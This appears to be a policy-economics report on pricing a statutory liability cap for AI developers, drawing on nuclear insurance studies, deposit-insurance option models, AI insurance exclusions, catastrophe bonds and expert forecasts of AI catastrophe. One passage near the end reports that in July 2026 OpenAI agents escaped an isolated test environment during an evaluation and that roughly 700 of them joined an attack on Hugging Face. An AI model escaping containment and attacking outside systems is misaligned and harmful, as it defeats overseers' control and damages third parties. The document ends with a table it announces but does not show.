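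The report's average of $600,000 a year is inconsistent with its other figures. It describes an accident that causes $500 billion of damage and happens three times in 100 million years, which would cost an average of $15,000 a year, a fortieth as much. To average $600,000, the accident would have to happen about once in 830,000 years. That is close to the once-in-a-million-years limits that the report quotes from the Surry study, so the printed frequency is probably the mistake. Either way, the subsidy is small compared with the price of electricity, provided that the engineers were right about the risk at Surry.

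Koplow (2011), in *Nuclear Power*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the budget office had explained too little of its method for outsiders to judge its low estimate. He also discussed a French estimate by Fiore of €3.3 million or less per reactor-year, well under 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. For his own totals, he used a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $8 million to $200 million per reactor-year. Its low end is above both estimates he was criticising. Its high end comes from Heyes, whose range Koplow gives as 0.5 to 2.5 cents, although the article in *Regulation* gives 0.5 to 30 cents.

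Koplow argues more convincingly that the cap is worth less than its nominal amount, because reactor owners would pay their share of a large accident in yearly instalments over about seven years. Using a discount rate of 12 percent, he calculated that the $12.7 billion nominally available in 2010 was worth only about $8.5 billion at the time of an accident. Some owners might also default before they finish paying. Owners would therefore cover less of the loss than the statutory limit, which matters a great deal if the worst accident costs $10 billion but hardly at all if it costs $500 billion.

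He also asked why the industry had fought for half a century to keep a protection worth so little. Heyes had also inferred from the industry's lobbying that the protection was worth more, and Vice President Dick Cheney had said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without renewal. Koplow suggested that lenders charge reactor owners less because of the cap, a benefit that estimates of expected damages leave out. Horst acknowledged that insurers might refuse to offer complete cover at any price, in which case new construction could depend on the cap even if the expected losses above it were tiny. Both explanations are consistent with the low estimates, because an expected loss of a few thousand dollars a year can still include a small chance of a ruinous one.

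### From a small policy to a cap in the billions

Dubin and Rothwell's method needs only an insurance premium and one expert's estimate of the worst case, so someone could apply it to AI as soon as insurers sell developers a standard policy. In the nuclear case, the result depends mostly on the worst-case estimate, which came from the NRC. In Horst's corrected version with the $560 million cap, doubling the NRC's probability of a $10 billion accident raises the subsidy by about 73 percent, while doubling the claims that insurers expect raises it by about 17 percent. AI has no equivalent of the NRC's accident studies on which to base a worst-case estimate.

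Without that second number, the analyst has to choose the tail exponent. Suppose an insurer sells an AI developer cover for losses between $1 million and $160 million and expects to pay $280,000 a year in claims, as in the 1990 paper. The developer again has a $20 billion cap and $800 billion in assets. A power law fitted to that $280,000 puts the yearly cost of the layer above the cap at $3.1 million if the exponent is 0.7, $200,000 if it is 1, and $1,800 if it is 1.5. The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest. When forecasters agreed on the chance of a loss above $1 billion, the highest estimate from the same three exponents was only 44 times the lowest.

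The gap widens because the policy stops so far below the cap. The original nuclear cap was 3.5 times the top of the insurers' layer. A $20 billion cap on an AI developer would be 125 times the top of this policy, and the developer's assets would be 5,000 times the top. A small disagreement about the exponent makes a larger difference the further the estimate extends above the policy.

Policies covering larger losses would help more than additional small ones. If insurers sold a layer from $5 billion to $10 billion and the analyst knew the claims they expected on it, the three exponents would give values for the cap that differed by a factor of nine. There is a nuclear precedent for large limits, though for a different risk. Koplow found that the owner of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland carried about $6.5 billion of insurance for its own property and lost business, 14 times what the law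 required it to provide for other people's losses.

The insurer's expected claims would be uncertain too. The same $400,000 nuclear premium implied expected claims of either $280,000 or $90,000, depending on how much of it went on refunds and expenses. In a new market, insurers may add a large margin because they do not know the risk. An analyst who mistook that margin for expected claims would overstate the subsidy.

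The check that shows the 1990 error works for any cap. Dividing the most that a cap could save the developer in one accident by the claimed yearly subsidy gives the longest possible average time between accidents above the cap. The $20 billion cap could save the developer with $800 billion in assets at most $780 billion per accident. A claim that the cap is worth $2 billion a year therefore implies that accidents above $20 billion happen at least once every 390 years on average, and more often if some of them cost less than $800 billion.

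## Market prices and the charge for bearing catastrophe risk

Dubin and Rothwell could learn something about the risk of nuclear accidents from an insurance premium because insurers had sold reactor cover for decades. An analyst valuing a liability cap for an AI developer has less evidence, but could look at developers' share prices, the insurance they can buy, and catastrophe bonds. Premiums and bond yields include a risk load, the amount an insurer or investor charges above the expected loss for bearing the risk. The analyst has to separate the load from the expected loss and decide whether to count it as part of the subsidy.

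### Working back from share prices

Miller inferred the value and volatility of firms' assets from their share prices. Ronn and Verma had done the same for banks in 1986 to value deposit insurance, and Maude and Perraudin later applied the same four-step method to eight large British banks.

1. Take the debts, *D*, from the bank's accounts. Take the total value of the shares, *E*, and their volatility, *σ*ₑ, from the stock market.
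2. Write the value of the shares as the price of a call on the assets, *A*, with the debts as the strike: *E* = *A* *N*(*d*₁) − *D* *N*(*d*₂).
3. Add a second equation, *σ*ₑ*E* = *σ* *A* *N*(*d*₁). It holds because a 1 percent change in the assets moves the much smaller value of the shares by more than 1 percent.
4. Solve the two equations for *A* and *σ*, and put the results into Merton's formula for the guarantee.

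Suppose a bank owes $100 billion, its shares are worth $5 billion and their volatility is 60 percent a year. If we leave out interest, as Ronn and Verma did, the equations imply that the bank's assets are worth $104.93 billion and have a volatility of 3 percent. A one-year guarantee is then worth about $74 million, or 7 cents per $100 of debt. If the shares were half as volatile, the guarantee would be worth less than $1 million.

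Two of the inputs, the closure threshold and the one-year term, were assumptions. Ronn and Verma assumed that regulators would top up a bank whose assets had fallen to between 97 and 100 percent of its debts, and would close it only below 97 percent. Maude and Perraudin thought this threshold difficult or impossible to observe, and called the one-year term arbitrary.

The method can also work for a new product. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Acker and Jacewitz priced insurance for stablecoins, crypto tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. The issuers had no traded shares, but the coins traded every day, so Acker and Jacewitz estimated volatility from 90 days of coin prices. Some issuers voluntarily published their assets and liabilities, and Acker and Jacewitz assumed that an issuer's capital (assets minus liabilities) stayed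 constant between reports.

For four unnamed issuers, the yearly cost of a 90-day guarantee ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents per dollar insured. The cost rose for most of them during the banking turmoil of March 2023. The average has stayed below 2 cents since late 2022, as volatility fell and issuers built up capital. US banks pay between 0.025 and 0.42 cents for deposit insurance, but the economists caution against a direct comparison.

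An option formula could price insurance on stablecoins without a record of insured losses because coin prices moved whenever holders' confidence in an issuer changed. A coin that traded at exactly one dollar until the day it collapsed would have had no measured volatility, and the formula would have priced its insurance at close to zero. An AI catastrophe could likewise come without any earlier movement in market prices.

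### Why a developer's shares would reveal little

Analysts may soon have share prices to work with. Anthropic's initial public offering reportedly drew orders for about six times as many shares as were for sale, according to *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, an article from the law firm Hunton.

Suppose that a listed developer would be worth $800 billion if it could never cause a catastrophe, and that investors discount its profits at 5 percent a year, net of growth. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that wipes out the shares would lower that value by about 2 percent, or $16 billion. Shares in a fast-growing technology company can move that much in a day. To find the discount, an analyst would have to know within a percent or so what the company was worth without the risk. The effect of a $20 billion liability cap on the share price when Congress passed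 it would be no easier to detect, because the cap could remove only part of that 2 percent.

Volatility estimated from past prices would not capture catastrophe risk either. If a catastrophe has about a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 99 percent chance that ten years of daily prices would contain none. The measured volatility would then come from news about revenue, competitors and the cost of computing, and the option formula would give the price of insuring against an ordinary business failure.

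Shareholders of an $800 billion company lose everything whether the damage is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The share price could therefore reflect, at most, the probability that a loss exceeds the company's value. That probability would help in estimating the owners' gain from the cap, which also stops growing once damage exceeds the company's value. The cost of a public layer and the losses left with victims depend on how far damage exceeds that value, which the share price can't reflect because shareholders have nothing more to lose.

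### Cover on sale in 2026

Insurers publicise the limits of their AI policies more readily than the premiums. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. CSIS puts the top limits for specialty AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per insured. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is 1.5 percent of a $20 billion cap. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

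Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion that the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

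Developers can also set up captives, which are insurance companies that they own. The premium a developer pays its captive is not evidence of what an outsider would charge.

Insurers are removing cover for AI from standard policies sold to businesses that use it. Template exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Hunton cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests, according to CSIS. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

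### Reading a refusal

An analyst can use an insurer's price to set an upper limit on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If an insurer willingly sells $50 million of cover for $2 million a year (an invented premium), it must expect to pay out less than $2 million a year on average, so it puts the annual chance of a full payout below 4 percent. A refusal to sell gives neither an upper nor a lower limit, because the insurer may think a disaster is likely, or may think it very unlikely but be unable to survive one.

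Insurers would still fear that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, even if they knew such faults were extremely rare. They also refuse cover because they know too little about the risk. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded that underwriters cannot evaluate the most capable models, partly because developers restrict access to them, and are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

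Ordinary lawsuits also explain part of the shortage. CSIS lists losses from AI errors and disputes ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A settlement that large gives insurers reason to keep their limits low even if they ignore catastrophes such as pandemics or power grid failures.

The history of terrorism insurance suggests that neither an insurer's willingness to cover a risk nor its refusal is a reliable guide to the odds of a loss. Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies without pricing it properly, and afterwards they rushed to exclude it. Something similar is happening with AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies that nobody priced for it. Insurers are therefore covering some AI risk without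 charging for it while refusing to cover it elsewhere. The refusals may not last. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

### Paying for more than the expected loss

Catastrophe bonds show the risk load most clearly. Investors put up the whole sum in advance as collateral and are paid interest for the risk of losing it in a defined disaster. Drawing on data from Artemis, which tracks this market, Reti and Weil (2026) report in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that investors have earned roughly two to five times the expected loss, and more for new or poorly modelled risks.

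The load also varies with the market. Sponsors issued a record $25.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in 2025, 45 percent more than in 2024, and many funds earned double-digit returns for a third year in a row, according to Patria.cz's *Z okraje do mainstreamu* (2026). Some of that return paid investors for the risk of disasters that did not happen, so we cannot conclude from a run of good years that they charged too much.

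The layer between $20 billion and $800 billion has an expected cost of $37 million a year at a tail exponent of 1. Multiplying that by two to five gives a price of $74 million to $185 million a year. If the exponent could be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.5, the highest estimate is about 110 times the lowest, compared with 44 times before applying the multiple.

Multiples of expected loss from existing bonds may not hold for such a remote layer. Suppose investors put up $50 million of collateral against an event with a 1 percent yearly chance, and want a load of 4 percent a year for tying up their money and bearing the risk. They charge $0.5 million for the expected loss and $2 million for the load, which is five times the expected loss in total. If the chance were 0.1 percent and the load stayed at 4 percent, they would charge $2.05 million, or 41 times the expected loss. Investors would probably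 accept a smaller load for the safer bond, but any charge that depends on the amount of collateral makes the multiple rise as the event becomes rarer.

On the same terms, the load on $780 billion of collateral would be $31 billion a year. The cost of private cover measures the cap's value only if the developer would have bought that cover without the cap. No developer that could go uninsured would pay $31 billion a year to avoid losing its $800 billion once in a very long while, so the $31 billion should not be called the subsidy.

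### Losses that arrive when everyone is poorer

Part of the load pays for expenses and scarce capital, and another part depends on when the loss comes. People value an extra dollar more when they have less, so a security that loses money in bad times must offer a higher return than one that loses the same amount at random. Hurricanes rarely move the whole stock market, which is one reason investors like catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil expect that an AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would also make AI shares fall sharply. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch, which means many investors would lose money on both their bonds and their shares.

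In a standard model, a dollar received during a disaster that cuts people's spending by a fraction *d* is worth (1 − *d*)^(−*γ*) ordinary dollars, where *γ* measures how strongly people dislike risk. The table gives this factor for several illustrative values.

| Fall in spending | *γ* = 1 | *γ* = 3 | *γ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| 20 percent | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.05 |
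| 50 percent | 2 | 8 | 32 |

In the running example, the cap has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of saving the developer $780 billion, an expected gain of $0.78 billion a year. If the disaster cut spending by 20 percent and *γ* were 3, the cap would be worth about 1.95 times as much, or $1.52 billion a year. The cost to whoever bears the loss rises by the same factor. The adjustment would be negligible for an accident that did $30 billion of damage and didn't affect the rest of the economy, so applying one load to the entire layer would be wrong.

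### Whether the government should count the charge

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to value federal loans and loan guarantees by estimating the payments they expect, including losses from defaults, and discounting them at Treasury interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office also publishes fair-value estimates, which add the charge for market risk that private investors would demand.

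A public layer with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of paying $500 billion would cost $481 million under the first method, assuming payment is a year away and Treasury rates are 4 percent. With the factor of 1.95 from the table, its fair-value cost would be $939 million.

Defenders of discounting at Treasury rates point out that the government borrows at those rates and can spread a loss over many taxpayers and years. The Treasury never pays out the charge for market risk in cash, so counting it would make the reported deficit larger than the expected one. Supporters of fair value reply that the Treasury can borrow cheaply only because taxpayers back its debt. If the guarantee pays out in a slump, taxpayers must cover the loss when they can least afford it.

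The expected payment is the right figure for forecasting Treasury spending. Fair value better measures what the public gives away, and the argument for spreading losses weakens when the loss is a large fraction of the economy that must absorb it. Both methods start from the same probability, and in this example their results differ by a factor of two. That difference matters far less than a disagreement over whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

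The 1990 law would probably not settle how to record an AI backstop. The budget records most federal insurance programmes on a cash basis, when money is paid or received, so a liability backstop might show little or no cost until the year of the catastrophe.

### A public layer for terrorism

When Congress passed TRIA, the terrorism insurance law, in 2002, nobody could estimate the odds of another large attack. Under the current rules, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the losses above that, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme. An insurer with $10 billion of such premiums and $12 billion of terrorism claims would bear $4 billion, and the Treasury would pay $8 billion.

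The Treasury charges nothing in advance, but it can recover money afterwards through surcharges on policyholders. These reduce what taxpayers pay in the end, but policyholders who had no part in the attack have to pay them. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured parties less careful.

The Congressional Budget Office has had to estimate the programme's cost whenever Congress considered renewing it, though it has acknowledged that there is no reliable way to predict the damage terrorists will do in a given year. Its estimates are expected values, which are averages over outcomes ranging from no damage to very large damage, weighted by assumed probabilities. Each estimate can be treated as the premium that would just cover the government's losses on average. Congress can use the estimates to compare a bill that raises the insurers'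 deductible with one that does not, because both estimates are based on the same assumed attacks.

The same exercise for AI would require defining the event as well as estimating its odds. For terrorism, the secretary of the Treasury certifies whether an attack qualifies. CSIS wants an AI law to specify the kind of model failure covered, the size of loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the NotPetya cyberattack, after which the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion. If the official had wide discretion, an estimate of the layer's cost would also have to account for the chance that the government would decline to certify a real disaster.

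### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil want frontier developers to sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Each developer would pay investors a coupon that rises or falls with an independent index of its safety practices. A bond could pay out after a court award, after a measurable event such as an AI system acquiring resources beyond a set level, or when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. Court awards would match the harm most closely but take years. Industry totals would avoid disputes over blame, but each developer would then pay for the others' failures.

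They assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and add a load of four to six times that, for a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. That is five to seven times the expected loss, above the historical range they quote, which is reasonable for an untested risk. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, they could cover the coupons on $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Because the 2 percent is an assumption, the coupon is not evidence of the risk until somebody buys a bond at that price.

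No market for AI catastrophe bonds had formed by the time of *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger. Possible triggers, such as an outage at an AI provider or its withdrawal of a faulty model, may bear little relation to what insurers pay. According to another article in AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the proposal, investors would probably need a record of losses that AI does not have. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that the requirement for full collateral makes the bonds expensive. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

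Related markets have been slow too. In *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, Evans (2026) reported in September that no cyber catastrophe bonds of the kind sold privately to large institutions had been issued so far that year, and attributed this to conditions in the wider insurance market. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), a lawyer who arranges deals for investors to share in liability insurance said that only two of the four or five he had worked on in the previous year had reached the market, partly because of uncertainty about extreme losses. Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*, reported that brokers were planning bonds of up to $1 billion for AI data centres, which would mainly cover earthquakes and hurricanes.

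Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might, but investors could equally be avoiding the bonds because the trigger is vague or the market is too small to resell them in.

A successful sale would be much more informative, and the bonds could be small. Suppose one bond pays out if AI losses exceed $20 billion in a year and another pays out above $200 billion. Investors demand 1 percent a year above the riskless rate for the first and 0.25 percent for the second. If both premiums are four times the expected loss, the yearly chances are 0.25 percent and 0.0625 percent, and the tail exponent is 0.6. The layer from $20 billion to $800 billion then has an expected cost of about $420 million a year. If investors instead charge ten times the expected loss on the second bond, its chance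 is 0.025 percent, the exponent is 1 and the expected cost is $184 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 44 across the three assumed exponents. Varying the multiple on the first bond as well would widen the range, but probably not to anything near 44.

The prices would still leave out the worst cases. One reader objected to Reti and Weil that after the catastrophes people fear most, there would be no courts, measurement or industry left. An investor who expects nobody to be left to collect the collateral has no reason to charge for that risk, so the two bonds could trade as if the risk were low even if investors thought human extinction was a real possibility.

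## What expert forecasts of AI catastrophe imply for the subsidy

Market prices carry almost no information about the worst AI disasters, but since 2022 many experts and experienced forecasters have estimated their probability. An analyst could easily convert one of these estimates into a yearly accident rate and use it to price a liability cap, but nearly all of them concern disasters far larger than those that determine the cap's value.

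### Forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term questions in politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and competed for prizes. The table below gives their median forecasts, from a write-up Hadshar produced with the institute. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

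| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the institute also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who came closest. The AI experts who did this best gave a median probability of 3 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the median for all AI experts. But this group was only five of about 30 experts. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed.

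In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI disasters. The results, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe on the tournament's scale at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

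Merging the two sets into one forecast would require the probability of each scenario. The panel's 2025 report gives a figure of 23 percent for rapid progress, but this is the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who will say in 2030 that AI most resembles the rapid scenario, not the probability of that scenario. The report originally presented the figure as a plain probability, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording after a reader objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

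The largest of these surveys is by the research group AI Impacts, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the latest round, the group emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented,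 because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts sampled.

### Turning a probability by 2100 into a yearly rate

Suppose a disaster has the same chance *r* every year. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and this must equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the forecast for the whole period. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, uses this formula with *n* at 78, the number of years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. This converts the AI experts' 12 percent to 0.16 percent a year, or about 1 in 610, and the superforecasters' 2.13 percent to 0.028 percent a year, or about 1 in 3,600. The experts' annual rate is about six times the superforecasters'.

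That calculation spreads the risk evenly over the century, which neither group did. The forecasts for 2030 and 2050 imply a separate rate for each period.

| Period | AI experts, yearly rate | Superforecasters, yearly rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 0.044% | 0.0013% | 35 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.24% | 0.036% | 6.6 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.15% | 0.028% | 5.4 |

A cap that Congress passed in 2027 and reviewed after four years would cover only years on which the forecasts disagree most. Using the century's average risk for those years would overstate the risk almost fourfold on the experts' forecasts and about 22-fold on the superforecasters'. In 2022, superforecasters saw hardly any risk before 2030, so the value of a short-lived cap depends heavily on whether the analyst thinks events since 2022 have made that forecast outdated.

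The formula can't be applied directly to the AI Impacts median of 10 percent because the question, as Portfolio gives it, has no end date. That median works out to 0.14 percent a year if the respondents were thinking of the period up to 2100, and 0.35 percent a year if they were thinking of the next 30 years.

### How far apart individuals are

Medians hide most of the disagreement among forecasters. According to the same analysis of the tournament, when participants' forecasts of extinction from AI are expressed as yearly rates, the 95th percentile is about 489,000 times the 5th. Those rates correspond to a 37 percent and a roughly 1 in a million chance of extinction by 2100. The comparison leaves out seven participants who answered exactly zero. The mean yearly rate was 0.12 percent, the median 0.013 percent and the geometric mean 0.0055 percent, so the choice of average changes the estimate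 by up to a factor of 22.

The gap persisted when researchers brought the two sides together. In a project with 22 forecasters and experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

People who have worked at AI companies have given higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10 percent. That is at least 1 percent a year, about 27 times the rate implied by the tournament experts' median for extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,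 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in a series of interviews. The series' organisers acknowledge that the people who agreed to appear were mostly those with something to say.

Forecasters' track records do not help an analyst choose whose estimate to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-range predictions against events and found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked for odds and first gave examples of very unlikely events,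 the median was 1 in 30 million.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in expert forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst who used only each expert's best guess would leave out that half.

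### Disasters too large for the cap to matter

In the running example, the cap starts saving the owners money when the loss exceeds $20 billion, and the saving reaches its maximum of $780 billion at a loss of $800 billion.

*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a small play-money prediction market, counts each death as $10 million of damage. At that value, the cap starts to save the owners money at 2,000 deaths, and the saving stops growing at 80,000. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, ten thousand times the higher figure.

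In a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, the cap could save the developer's owners at most $780 billion. That is worth an average of $1.3 billion a year at the experts' rate and $0.2 billion at the superforecasters'. Both figures are upper estimates, because they assume that the developer would keep its full value after a tenth of humanity had died. The expected damage from such an event is $13 trillion a year at the experts' rate, but that doesn't measure the value of the cap.

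Extinction adds nothing to the value of the cap, because nobody would be left to claim damages. But a cap that made a developer less careful could raise the chance of extinction, and the owners' gain from the cap does not reflect that added risk to the public.

### Forecasts with a dollar threshold

Valuing the cap requires the yearly probability that one developer would owe more than $20 billion, more than $100 billion, and so on up to the value of the company. Few forecasts come close to providing these probabilities, and most of those that include dollar amounts also count other kinds of harm.

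The 2026 panel estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters nearly agree here, although their 2022 estimates for catastrophes differed by a factor of six. But at $10 million per death, 50 deaths come to $0.5 billion, one two-hundredth of the dollar threshold, so these are mainly forecasts of accidents that kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

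Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic". The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, reflects uncertainty in the panel's average answer, not the spread between experts.

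The severity levels have a gap where the cap begins to pay. In the definitions reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, a "severe" financial loss is between $100 million and $10 billion, and a "catastrophic" one starts at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose. Measured in deaths, "severe" runs from 100 to a million, so it doesn't distinguish 2,000 deaths from 80,000. The top level also includes a million deaths, which would be $10 trillion at the market's rate, and harms with no price, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

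Two other sources give forecasts for different loss amounts. In a July 2025 copy of the play-money market, traders put the chance of an AI incident costing $1 billion by the end of 2030 at 71 percent, with deaths converted into dollars. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a collection of questions from forecasting sites, records a 44 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. The table converts all four forecasts into average yearly rates.

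| Source | Event | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* | $1 billion, including deaths at $10 million each | 71% by 2030 | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | 21.5% by late 2030 | 4.7% |
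| *Probability of AI-caused disaster* | $1 trillion | 44% before 2070 | just over 1% |

The rates are hard to reconcile, because the Delphi experts gave one category of risk a higher yearly chance of causing a million deaths or $100 billion of damage than the panel gave all of AI for causing 50 deaths or the same damage. The intangible harms and the different periods may explain part of this. Saeri and colleagues also say that biases may have inflated the answers, although they found them consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They warn against adding up the probabilities of the 24 risks, because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated and nobody estimated the chance that at least one would occur.

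Unlike the other sources, the Delphi study compares two levels of care. The experts thought that if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would fall from 21.5 to about 12 percent, or from 4.7 to 2.5 percent a year. An analyst modelling how a cap changes a developer's behaviour could use that near-halving as a rough guide to how much risk is at stake. It is only a rough guide because the experts may have imagined quite different efforts and nobody asked them about liability.

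The 2026 panel also forecast one quantity purely in dollars, the losses from cybercrime that Americans report to the FBI. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. The $24 billion difference between the two medians is larger than the example's cap. But these losses come from many separate frauds, so they could reach the cap only if it applied to a developer's yearly total and courts held developers responsible for what criminals do with their models.

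### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) linked the Delphi results to this breach. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

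Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. SMARTmania's account of the investigation gives these counts but no dollar estimate of the damage. The 700 may be the most useful number for a valuation because it is evidence for the insurers' fear that many copies of a model can fail together.

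Incident counts do little to establish how often billion-dollar losses occur. If the industry has five incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million (both numbers are invented), extending a power law from $1 million to $1 billion gives a yearly rate of 4 percent with a tail exponent of 0.7, 0.5 percent with an exponent of 1, and 0.016 percent with an exponent of 1.5. The cap in the running example would then be worth $658 million, $18 million or $60,000 a year, so the highest value is about 11,000 times the lowest. Counting more small incidents would make the estimate of five a year more certain, but it would not narrow this range, which comes from uncertainty about the exponent.

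### A grid for the running example

The next table shows how the disagreement affects the running example by extending the earlier calculation, which used a yearly rate of 1 percent, to rates of 0.1 and 10 percent. Each cell gives the expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, of the layer from $20 billion to $800 billion. The rates and exponents are illustrative, not forecasts, and the results are not a published valuation of any real cap.

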